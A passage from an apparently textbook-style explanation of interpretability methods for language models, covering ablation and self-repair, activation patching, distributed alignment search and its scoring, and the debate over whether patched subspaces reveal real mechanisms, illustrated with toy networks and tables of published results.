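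In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large if ablation also disrupts later layers. In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that normally adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" might therefore lower the logit by only 0.6.

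A simple formula from McGrath and colleagues shows how removal could have no effect at all:

y = x + f

Suppose the final result is y = x + f, where x is the output of the component under test and f is the response of later layers. If x is normally 5 and f is normally 0, but f becomes 5 when the component is removed, then y is 5 in both cases. This is self-repair. If f instead always equals −x, then y is 0 with or without the component. Ablation therefore gives the same null result whether the component normally supplies all of y or later layers always cancel its output.

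Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause. Self-repair was also incomplete in most layers, so measuring the logit carefully will often reveal an effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

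### Several routes to the same fact

The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found occurs at an earlier stage, when the model builds up information about the subject. Their search, illustrated by the prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, uses two operations on the subject's vector.

The first is called lock. The experimenter takes Merkel's vector after some layer and reuses it at every later layer, so that those layers cannot change it. If the model still answers "German", the subject's vector needed no further processing. The earliest layer at which this worked was, on average, 4.6 in the 32-layer LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in the 36-layer Qwen3 8B.

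The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. Each chosen layer receives the output of the previously chosen layer, while the skipped layers receive vectors from the Bill Gates run, where the answer is "English". If the answer is still "German", the model didn't need the skipped layers to retrieve the fact. Starting from Merkel's embedding, the search repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the published example, jumping to layer 5 changed the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 kept it as "German".

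For each model, Hochman and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 per cent in LLaMA, where most paths were an unbroken run of early layers.

When the search continued to deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80.1 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in LLaMA and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended on average at layers 13.9 and 18.1. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other.

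To find out what the finished vector contributes, they first removed it by replacing Merkel's vector with Gates's in all layers after the end of the path. The model lost the right answer in more than 99 per cent of cases for the original paths and about 95 per cent for the alternatives. The vector was clearly necessary in these runs, but the skipped layers already contained Gates's vectors, so the model had little else to use. The result doesn't show that the vector is equally necessary in a normal run.

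They also injected the finished vector into all higher layers while everything below came from the Gates run. For the original paths, LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56.1 per cent. For the alternatives, both failed in about 77 per cent. The finished vector had been enough in the lock test, where the lower layers still contained Merkel's own vectors. Without those vectors, it was not enough in about half of the cases, probably because the model also passes information from the subject to later words while it is still building the subject's vector. In another test, half of the original LLaMA paths needed at least one layer to pass information directly to later words in this way.

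The depth of the alternatives depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with a copy of Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's, the paths stayed about as long, but the alternatives finished at layers 17.7 and 20.9. They also caution that they don't know whether the models use these deeper routes in normal runs, because the routes might be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces information through them.

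### What each result permits

If an experimenter removes the subject's vector at layer 20 and the model still answers "Paris", the experimenter can conclude that, on these prompts and with this replacement, the model doesn't need the clean value at that site as long as the rest of the run is intact. Before claiming that the model doesn't normally use the site, the experimenter should check for a smaller shift in the logits, measure the site's direct effect before the ablation, and remove the site together with any likely backups. If the replacement came from a matched prompt, the experimenter should also check that the two subjects have different answers.

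Suppose instead that restoring the vector at layer 20 brings "Paris" back. The clean vector is then enough to produce the answer when combined with whatever the corruption left intact, usually including the relation words. This doesn't show when the model retrieved the fact, since the vector may carry either the retrieved attribute or only the landmark's identity. It can help to lock the vector so that no later layer can change it. If the answer still returns, any processing the subject's vector needed was complete by layer 20, although attention heads may still have to extract the attribute.

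Removal and restoration are more convincing together than separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining them with prompts that the experimenter did not use to find the site, and with control patches of unrelated activations. If patches at unrelated sites restore "Paris" just as often, the success at layer 20 is no reason to single out that layer.

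## Finding a subspace and scoring it

To test a claim about just one piece of information in a vector, such as a landmark's country, an experimenter has to find the directions that encode it. Three common methods are comparing class averages, taking the gradient of a quantity that later layers compute, and training a subspace until patching it has the predicted effect.

### Class averages and gradients

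Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a tiny network that is useful for comparing these methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the activation by (0.94, 0.34), which means that x₁ lies along a direction 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis. An experimenter who didn't know the weights would have to search for that direction.

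The simplest search compares averages:

v = average activation when x₁ is 1 − average activation when x₁ is 0, scaled to length one

Over all four inputs, the average activation is (0.77, 0.81) when x₁ = 1 and (−0.17, 0.47) when x₁ = 0. The difference is (0.94, 0.34), which is the correct direction for x₁. But if the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the same formula gives a direction at 65 degrees, which mixes x₁ with x₂. Similarly, the difference between average activations for landmarks in Paris and in Rome will also reflect the country and the language.

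A direction that separates two classes perfectly may still be useless for controlling the model's answers. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A direction computed from the class averages separated the two perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second direction, built from the model's output weights, separated the classes about as well but was almost perpendicular to the first. The experiment did not test patching along these directions, which might have had a different effect.

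The gradient method starts from a number m that later layers compute, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", or the attention score that a head gives to a word. The gradient lists how fast m changes with each entry of the activation:

v = gradient of m at the activation, scaled to length one

In the tiny network, m is h₁ + h₂ and the gradient is (1, 1), at 45 degrees. Moving in this direction changes the output fastest, but it isn't the direction of x₁, because both inputs affect the output. Patching along it transfers the whole sum from the source run, so the network gives the source's answer. In a real model, the gradient also describes only small changes around one activation, while a patch can be large. Mueller and colleagues note a similar problem when a single gradient is used to estimate the effect of patching whole components, and say that combining gradients from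 several steps gives a better estimate.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' own method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the subspace directly on the effect of patching it:

1. The experimenter writes down a hypothesised causal model. For the tiny network, it copies x₁ into a variable A and x₂ into a variable B, then answers "true" if both are 1.
2. The experimenter picks a site and a number of dimensions k. DAS starts with a random rotation R of the activation space at that site and assigns the first k rotated coordinates to A.
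3. For each pair of prompts, DAS rotates the base and source activations, overwrites the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. The rest of the network then runs as usual.
4. The causal model supplies the predicted answer, with A taken from the source and everything else from the base. The loss is −log of the probability that the patched network gives to this answer.
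5. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss over many pairs. The network's weights stay frozen.

When k is 1, step 3 is the same as patching along a single direction. Huang and colleagues save computation by learning only the k directions they patch, since the other axes don't affect the result.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs for which the patched network gives the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested

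Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). The causal model outputs "true" when it takes A from the source and B from the base. Patching the first neuron gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the pair counts as a failure. Patching along (0.94, 0.34) gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are sixteen pairs:

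| Patched direction | Right when the answer should change | Right when it should stay the same | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 75% |
| First neuron | 3 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 94% |
| Gradient, 45° | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Class averages, only (0, 0) and (1, 1), 65° | 2 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 69% |
| Class averages, all inputs, 20° | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 100% |

In this example, an experimenter could get an IIA of 75 per cent without patching anything. A paper should therefore report the score without a patch, and preferably separate scores for pairs whose answer should change and pairs whose answer should not. Even a perfect IIA doesn't determine the direction exactly, because patching along any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the right answer for all sixteen pairs.

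A perfect IIA can also be misleading about what the subspace carries. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, with "taxi" in place of "car", for example. DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100 per cent. A second search inside that subspace split it into parts that carried the identities of the individual words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. The subspace apparently held the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Similarly, a subspace that seems to carry a landmark's country could instead carry the landmark's identity.

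### Success without discovery

DAS picks its subspace from a very large set of candidates. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) independent numbers, which is 4,095 for one direction in a 4,096-dimensional vector and about 508,000 for a 128-dimensional subspace. One task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has only 110 training examples. With so few examples to constrain those numbers, the search can fit chance patterns in the training pairs.

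Researchers therefore need to score the subspace on new examples, and the score can depend on what is new about them. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the activations of Llama 2 7B. On new sentence templates about familiar subjects, the classifiers were almost perfect for every attribute. On new subjects, they were right 96 per cent of the time for a city's continent, 78 per cent for its country, 18 per cent for its latitude and 1 per cent for a Nobel laureate's year of birth. The birth-year classifier had apparently memorised which laureate goes with which year.

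A DAS subspace could rely on similar associations. Huang and colleagues therefore hold out subjects in one test and templates in another. An experimenter studying landmarks should do both, and also hold out some facts whose answers never occur in training. For example, if no training pair has a landmark in Madrid, success on Madrid can't come from a memorised link to that answer.

Another check is to patch random subspaces of the same size. In a d-dimensional activation space, a random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of the squared length of the difference between the base and source activations. When d is 4,096, this fraction is almost zero for one direction but half for 2,048 dimensions, the largest size that Huang and colleagues tried, so a random subspace that large may well change the answer. Galeone and colleagues used this kind of control in an experiment on output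 formatting, where one direction removed unwanted formatting marks from every answer and none of 100 random directions of the same strength had any effect.

A random subspace is a weak baseline for one found by optimisation. A more demanding test is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues did this with a task of judging whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. DAS could not beat the 50 per cent expected by chance in small random networks, but its IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large layers is less reassuring, because it shows that the search can raise IIA in a wide enough layer even when the network has learned nothing.

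### What unrestricted maps can fit

DAS only rotates the activation space, so it can find lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but not curved structures. More generally, an experimenter can convert activations into new coordinates with any invertible function, patch some of the coordinates and convert back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this function an alignment map and examines what happens when it can be arbitrarily complicated.

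They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare in each layer.
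- The network solves the task.

If every input has a different activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its vector, compute the algorithm's variable and write the result into one coordinate. After the patch, the inverse map can return an activation vector that makes the later layers produce the predicted output. The map and its inverse have then performed the algorithm's computation, so the perfect match gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

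Sutter and colleagues also argue that these assumptions are realistic. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs.

Their experiments show that training often does find one. On the same matching task, with a three-layer network of 16 neurons per layer, complicated non-linear maps reached an IIA above 80 per cent before the network had been trained. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size.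 Only the two largest models learned the task, so on this evidence an experimenter could "find" the algorithm in a model that can't do the task.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy, and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. A rotation can rearrange the information in the activations but can't compute much that is new from it, so it is harder for the search to find a map that solves the task in place of the model.

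But restricting the map to rotations assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly, so DAS will miss a variable that is encoded non-linearly. In the third layer of the trained matching network, linear maps scored poorly and non-linear maps scored almost perfectly. Either the layer encodes the variable non-linearly or the non-linear map computed the variable itself, and IIA doesn't distinguish between the two. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

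Negative results are ambiguous in the same way. When Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for the carried digit in two-digit addition, the average IIA was only 54 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and the results in Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The researchers suggest that these models may have no such variable or may encode it non-linearly.

In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complicated maps failed on the randomly initialised model, so the earlier perfect scores on random weights had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached 100 per cent, and linear maps did reasonably well. This is only one task, and a map that works on new names may still perform some of the computation credited to the model, but any claim based on a non-linear map is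 weak without a test on new names.

### Changing the country but not the language

Patching from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the target attribute and leave the others alone. Huang and colleagues' benchmark, RAVEL, scores the two halves of this test separately:

cause = share of patches that change the target attribute to the source's value

isolation = average, over the other attributes, of the share of patches that leave the attribute unchanged

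The combined score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A subspace with no effect would score 0 for cause and close to 100 for isolation, so its combined score would be about 50. Many published scores look less impressive when compared with this baseline.

Ordinary DAS trains only for cause. Huang and colleagues also developed a multi-task version, whose loss includes a penalty for changing the other attributes. They tested both on Llama 2 7B with cities that the search had not seen, at the last token of the city's name in layer 16. The scores in per cent were:

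| Target attribute | DAS, cause | DAS, isolation | Multi-task DAS, cause | Multi-task DAS, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |

Patching the country subspace from ordinary DAS usually changed the city's other attributes too, despite the subspace's good score in the first column. Multi-task DAS fixed most of this but was considerably less effective. On new templates, its language subspace had an isolation score of 90.3 and a cause score of only 20.0, so the other attributes stayed the same partly because patching it had very little effect.

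Across five types of subject, including verbs and occupations, multi-task DAS had a combined score of 60.1 on new subjects, compared with 56.5 for ordinary DAS and 40.5 for replacing the whole vector. Multi-task DAS scored about ten points higher than a subspace that has no effect.

The subspace's size and layer also affect these scores. Larger subspaces generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores. For the country attribute, multi-task DAS found a fairly effective subspace from layer 8, but isolation rose from about 50 to 80 per cent between layers 8 and 16. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't separate a city's attributes.

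Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language. The model might store the two together, or it might compute the language from the country. In the second case, a patch that changes France to Japan should also change French to Japanese, so even a correct country subspace would get a lower isolation score. Isolation also covers only the attributes on the list, so a subspace that doesn't affect the language or continent might still change the city's population.

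Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL's country, continent and language questions in their own benchmark, but reported a single IIA. Half of the test questions ask about the patched attribute and half about another one, so doing nothing should again score about 50, or more if some pairs of cities share the attribute. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, added results for two new methods from a competition based on the benchmark. Both methods extend DAS with non-linear functions, one with a simple function and the other with a small trained network. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets, was:

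| Method | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 47 (53) | 53 (62) | 47 (57) |
| DAS | 58 (64) | 75 (83) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 70 (79) | 84 (89) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small trained network | 70 (78) | 83 (89) | 72 (79) |

DAS was the best of the original methods on these questions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without labels, generally did no better than selecting individual neurons. Other unsupervised methods search for subspaces that control whether a model relies on its context or its memory.

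The new methods raised the country score by twelve points, but Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may find variables that the model does not contain, and call for more controls. The small trained network did no better here than the simple function, so the extra flexibility does not seem to explain the gain. Running both methods on an untrained Llama with new cities would be a more direct test. Even a linear subspace that passes every check so far may have no role in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection to directions that DAS finds in MLP layers.

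## Checking that the subspace matters when the model runs normally

DAS searches for a direction that changes the model's answer as predicted when patched, but its loss doesn't measure what that direction does when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in practice, DAS can find a direction that pushes the model towards the predicted answer even in a layer that plays almost no part in the task, because the patch activates a path that normal runs don't use. The argument requires only the patching formula and a null space.

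### How a patch opens an unused path

A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output. When an activation affects later layers only through a matrix W, as the hidden activations of an MLP layer do through its down-projection, this is true of every direction in the null space of W. A direction is dormant if changing the activation along it could change the output, but the activation's component along it is almost the same on all the prompts in question.

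Let n be a disconnected direction and r a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and of length one. Patching along n has no effect because W discards the change. Patching along r has no effect because the source and base have the same value there. But now take an equal mixture of the two:

v = (n + r) / √2

The source and base differ along n and not along r, so

v·source − v·base = (n·source − n·base) / √2

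The patch adds this amount of v to the base activation. W discards the n part of v and passes on the r part:

W·patched = W·base + ½ (n·source − n·base) Wr

The prompts' activations differ along n, which has no effect on the model's output. The patch turns that difference into a change along r, which would affect the output, but activations never vary along r in normal runs.

In the two-neuron example at the start, where W = (0 1), the horizontal axis was disconnected and the vertical axis was dormant. Patching along (0.6, 0.8) raised W's output from 1 to 3.4. An equal mixture would raise it to 3.5. If v makes an angle α with n, the factor ½ becomes cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the mixture is equal. Since DAS favors stronger effects, we should expect it to find roughly equal mixtures wherever it uses such a pair.

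### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It multiplies a number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then takes their dot product with w₂ = (0, 2, 1):

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The unit h₁ holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ appears to carry the input to the output.

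Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their projections onto v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

| Patched direction | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
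| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, as patching h₃ does, so its interchange intervention accuracy would be 100 per cent. But after the patch h₂ is 2, whereas without the patch it is zero for every input.

### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real model, using the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on about 99 per cent of prompts.

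They relied on Wang and colleagues' analysis of this task. In that account, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal, at the final token, about which name to avoid. The signal mainly encodes a position, such as "not the second name". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

The source prompt swaps the first two names: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". In both prompts, Mary is the right answer and John is the repeated name, so a patch that carried either name would change nothing. A patch that carried the position should make the later heads avoid Mary's position in the base prompt and copy "John", an answer that neither prompt would normally produce. Success on these pairs is therefore evidence about name order rather than the names themselves.

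They trained one DAS direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. Both sites lie between the attention heads that write the signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little. The test prompts used a new sentence template with new names, objects and places.

The main measure was the fractional decrease in the logit difference, averaged over prompts:

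L = logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name

decrease = 1 − (L after the patch ÷ L before the patch)

A decrease of 0 per cent means the patch had no effect, and 100 per cent means it made the two names equally likely. Above 100 per cent, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A negative value means the patch increased the right name's advantage. They also counted how often the patched model predicted the repeated name.

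As a control, they split each direction into a part in the null space of the matrix that reads it and a part in the row space, the set of all directions perpendicular to the null space. They then patched along each part alone.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
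| Its null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP activation transfers everything the source run computed there, and it made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching just one direction in that activation moved the model almost halfway to a tie. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's null-space part was removed, even though this part has no effect by itself. We would expect this from a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

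Two other measurements fit this explanation. The null-space and row-space parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to an equal mixture, and the null-space part separated the two name orders much more clearly. In normal runs, the MLP's output differed only slightly between the two name orders along the direction that most affects the attention of the name-copying heads. After the patch, it differed strongly and in the opposite direction.

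The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the control. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects those heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

However, the two controls are not quite the same. At least one later component reads from every direction in the residual stream after layer 8, so the researchers used the query matrices of the three name-copying heads as a substitute. The part they removed can still affect the output through other components, and it had a 13.9 per cent effect on its own. The direction that DAS found had 91 per cent of its length in the row space of those matrices, compared with the half expected for a random direction.

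Makelov and colleagues report that intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP is misleading in the same way as intervening on a single direction. The intervention decreased the logit difference by 62 per cent and flipped 13 per cent of answers.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the MLP in layer 8 helps with the task in a way earlier researchers had missed. They made a second MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real one. They left the real MLP in place, trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden activations, and added to the real MLP's output only the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. Random weights contain nothing learned about name order, so the effect must depend on where the MLP sits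 in the network.

Their general argument explains why an MLP's position is enough. Suppose one attention head writes a feature into the residual stream and a later head reads it. Every MLP in between receives the feature as part of its input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature. Some of this variation will almost certainly fall in the large null space of the down-projection, which gives a disconnected direction that tracks the feature.

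The down-projection has full rank, so it can also produce an output along any direction in the residual stream. Some hidden direction will therefore write the feature in the form that the later head reads. If the MLP doesn't normally write the feature, that direction is dormant, and DAS can combine it with the disconnected one. This argument doesn't depend on what the MLP does for the model. Makelov and colleagues support both steps with calculations and measurements, but they demonstrate the complete effect on only two tasks, this one and factual recall.

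Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel out, so patching one upsets the balance. This would also explain why patching the whole MLP did so little. Cancellation does happen in language models, since researchers have found whole attention heads that work against others. But this could only be the general explanation if nearly every MLP between two communicating heads had features that are individually strong and cancel almost exactly. The random MLP result makes this even less plausible, because training could not have arranged the cancellation there.

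Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead. The residual stream vector at a given token already includes everything earlier layers wrote there, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch the way the name-order signal bypasses the MLP.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They object to the evidence, the test and the interpretation.

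The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, DAS reached an accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. A researcher judging by accuracy would not have claimed that the MLP carries the name order.

They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 per cent and a patch lowers this to 50.25 per cent, the logit difference falls by about half, although the behaviour has barely changed. The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to the prompts in this experiment, where the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A decrease of 46.7 per cent would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1. That is a real change, and it could matter in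 a model that spreads a signal over several components, as Makelov and colleagues point out, but it wouldn't support the claim that the direction determines the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that variation in null directions is a normal feature of activation geometry. The inputs determine how activations vary, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but consider this a fact about how networks represent information.

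They object to the test itself because it can reject a direction everyone considers good. They demonstrate this with h₃ in the three-unit network.

### Checking the toy algebra

In that network, the row space is the line through w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the row-space part, without rescaling it, changes the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching with the full direction changes it to 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so by this test h₃ looks illusory.

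The same calculation for the suspect mixture of h₁ and h₂ gives a row-space part of about (0, 0.57, 0.28) and an output of 2.6. This keeps 40 per cent of the effect, which is more than the good direction keeps.

But the patching formula is meant for vectors of length one, and these parts are shorter. The formula uses the vector twice, first to measure the difference between the source and base and then to write that difference in, so shortening the vector multiplies the effect by the square of its length. The squared lengths are 0.2 and 0.4, equal to the shares of the effect that remained. Rescaled to length one, both parts become the same vector, (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives 5.

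| Direction | Output with the full direction | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code does rescale the parts, and that this makes the loss for h₃ even larger. But according to the algebra, rescaling removes the loss completely. Even so, the test doesn't work on this network, because with rescaling the suspect direction passes too. The network has a single output number, so its row space is a line, and every direction with any row-space part ends up with the same control.

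The three-unit network shows how the effect can arise, but this test cannot settle the dispute there because it doesn't identify which direction really carries the signal. We can write the network's output as x − x + x, where the mixture of h₁ and h₂ contributes x, the perpendicular direction (−1/√2, 1/√2, 0) contributes −x, and h₃ contributes the final x. Both papers acknowledge that a change of coordinates can make the suspect direction look like the one that carries the signal. Patching h₃ also gives (1, 0, 5), an activation that no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are equal for every input.

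In GPT-2 Small, the row space has 768 dimensions, so the control doesn't reduce to one fixed vector. Because the control there uses a rescaled row-space part, the fall from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent isn't due to shortening either. To see what it does measure, write Δ for the source activation minus the base activation, and split v into its two parts before any rescaling. Wu and colleagues derive the change in the MLP's output:

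change = (v_null·Δ + v_row·Δ) W v_row

If the logits respond roughly in proportion to this change, the published lengths and percentages imply that, per unit of length, the paired prompts differed about six times as much along the null-space part as along the row-space part. The test therefore measures how dormant the row-space part is compared with the null-space part.

### What survives on each side

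Wu and colleagues are right that a large null-space component is no reason to dismiss a direction, and that researchers who report a logit shift should also report the share of answers that changed. Makelov and colleagues' main evidence still holds, because their results for the whole MLP and with random weights don't depend on the null-space test. Together, these two results are good evidence that a successful patch inside an MLP doesn't show that the MLP takes part in the task.

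The two groups hardly disagree about GPT-2 Small itself. Wu and colleagues conclude from their own results that the MLP activations contain almost no information about name order. They trace most of this information to attention in layer 8. DAS accuracy was about 11 per cent in the residual stream entering that layer, 48 per cent in the attention output and 69 per cent in the residual stream leaving it. No single head in the layer had an accuracy above zero, so the signal seems to be spread over several heads.

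Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that whether a patch like the one in the MLP is a problem depends on the claim. A patch that works through a path the model doesn't normally use can support the claim that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses the direction. They consider unnatural values harmless to many claims if later computation ignores them, but potentially pernicious if they activate a hidden pathway.

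Grant and colleagues also show that methods other than DAS are at risk. In one example, they take the difference between the average activations of two classes and add it to an activation in a small network. For one of the two inputs, the network's decision flips only because this addition activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

### Later tests in larger models

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar effects in larger models. Both patched the residual stream rather than the hidden activations of an MLP, so they are not exact replications, but they do show whether this change is enough to avoid the problem.

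Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared DAS directions with patches of the whole vector at the same site. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions that span the space add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, the three contributions are 4, −4 and 4, so patching the whole vector changes the output by 4. By their formula, patching along the strongest direction would change the output by about 8.3, to about 9.3, although neither input gives more than 5.

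An objective that rewards ever larger effects will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the final token's vector after the last layer, where patching the whole vector has the same effect as swapping the entire input. Patching the subspace that DAS found with its usual loss typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect across models. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the swap instead, it usually came within a few per cent. In each of three model families, the excess was larger in the largest model than in the smallest, so scale doesn't seem to solve the problem.

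They also mapped sites throughout the network in the six smallest models, which have up to a billion parameters. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one movie-review task, patching the whole vector at the word "cherished" had 9 per cent of the effect of swapping the input, while patching the DAS direction there had 86 per cent.

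At 4,300 sites, patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence, but patching the subspace found by DAS did. The MLP of GPT-2 Small shows the same pattern. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of swapping the input, though one in ten exceeded 43 per cent. Keeping later attention patterns fixed removed three quarters of the total effect at these sites. Maps of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters looked much the same, but they covered only three tasks.

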